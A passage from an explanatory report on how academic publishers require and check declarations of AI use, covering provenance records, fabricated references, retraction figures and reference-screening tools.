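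A declaration of AI use can also mislead. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a paper whose authors acknowledged using AI for "partial language editing" and said they had reviewed the content. The paper cited an article attributed to Retraction Watch's cofounder, who never wrote it. The authors explained that they had asked ChatGPT to make sure the references had no mistakes, which the acknowledgment did not mention.

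A more specific declaration can at least show an editor what to check. Elsevier requires authors to declare any AI tool they use to select, collate, generate or edit references, though not ordinary reference software. Under that rule, the PNAS commentary would have had to mention Copilot, and an editor could have checked the reference list first.

Some publishers want more detail about AI use than others. PLOS requires authors to explain which parts of an article AI affected and how they validated its output, according to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*. *Science* asks for the full prompts, according to BioRender's summary of its policy. Elsevier advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and tracked changes in case an editor asks for them. These records could settle a dispute, but readers of the article don't see them.

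In a third approach, authors supply a structured record of what the AI did. The AI Declaration Format, proposed in April 2026, and the AI Provenance Passport, proposed in July, both work this way. For the PNAS commentary, a useful record would have contained the identifiers given to Copilot, the references it returned and the name of whoever compared them. Software could then have matched each identifier to its reference, and editors could have seen from a missing name that the references might not have been checked.

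Records like this might have helped in another case. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial about academic freedom in November 2026 because the journal's own editors could not explain how fake references had got into it.

A record of AI use describes steps in the work, though, and a reader usually starts from a sentence in the paper. The reader can't use the record to find the evidence for that sentence unless it links sentences to steps, as the claim graphs described earlier do. Authors also fill in the record themselves, so they can name a person who never checked anything. The complete set of prompts from a long project may also be too much for anyone to read.

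### Whether the rules work

There is little direct evidence on how many authors comply with disclosure rules. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and required authors to attest that they had followed the rule. It later published a post about AI-generated papers in that track, which suggests that some authors broke the rule despite attesting that they had followed it.

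Retractions show that publishers are acting on machine-generated text. Sokolov's *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* found that 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 carried the Retraction Watch tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. None of these came from Hindawi, the publisher whose mass cleanup dominated the 2023 figures. The share doesn't measure how often authors break the rules, because it depends on where publishers look and could rise if they look harder.

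The evidence on reference screening is mixed. The chief executive of Grounded AI, which sells a screening tool, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work, which would mean that publishers stop most of them. But Zhao and colleagues found that about 85% of fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints survived into the journal version. Both can be true if journals mostly reject bad papers for other reasons and seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept. All five publishers in the *Nature* analysis said they check references, yet each had more than five publications with references that the manual check could not validate.

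The effect of arXiv's ban would be easier to measure. Researchers could use Zhao and colleagues' method to compare hallucinated references on arXiv and bioRxiv before and after May 2026, provided bioRxiv did not introduce a similar penalty. Without this comparison, arXiv might credit the ban with a fall in hallucinated references that came from better models. Such a fall may already have begun, since the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for November 28 suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

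Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found almost no fabrications, because these tools retrieve real papers and use code to verify the citations. The remaining problems were small errors copied from the databases and real papers cited for claims they don't support. Under Elsevier's policy, authors are responsible for confirming that they have represented their sources correctly.
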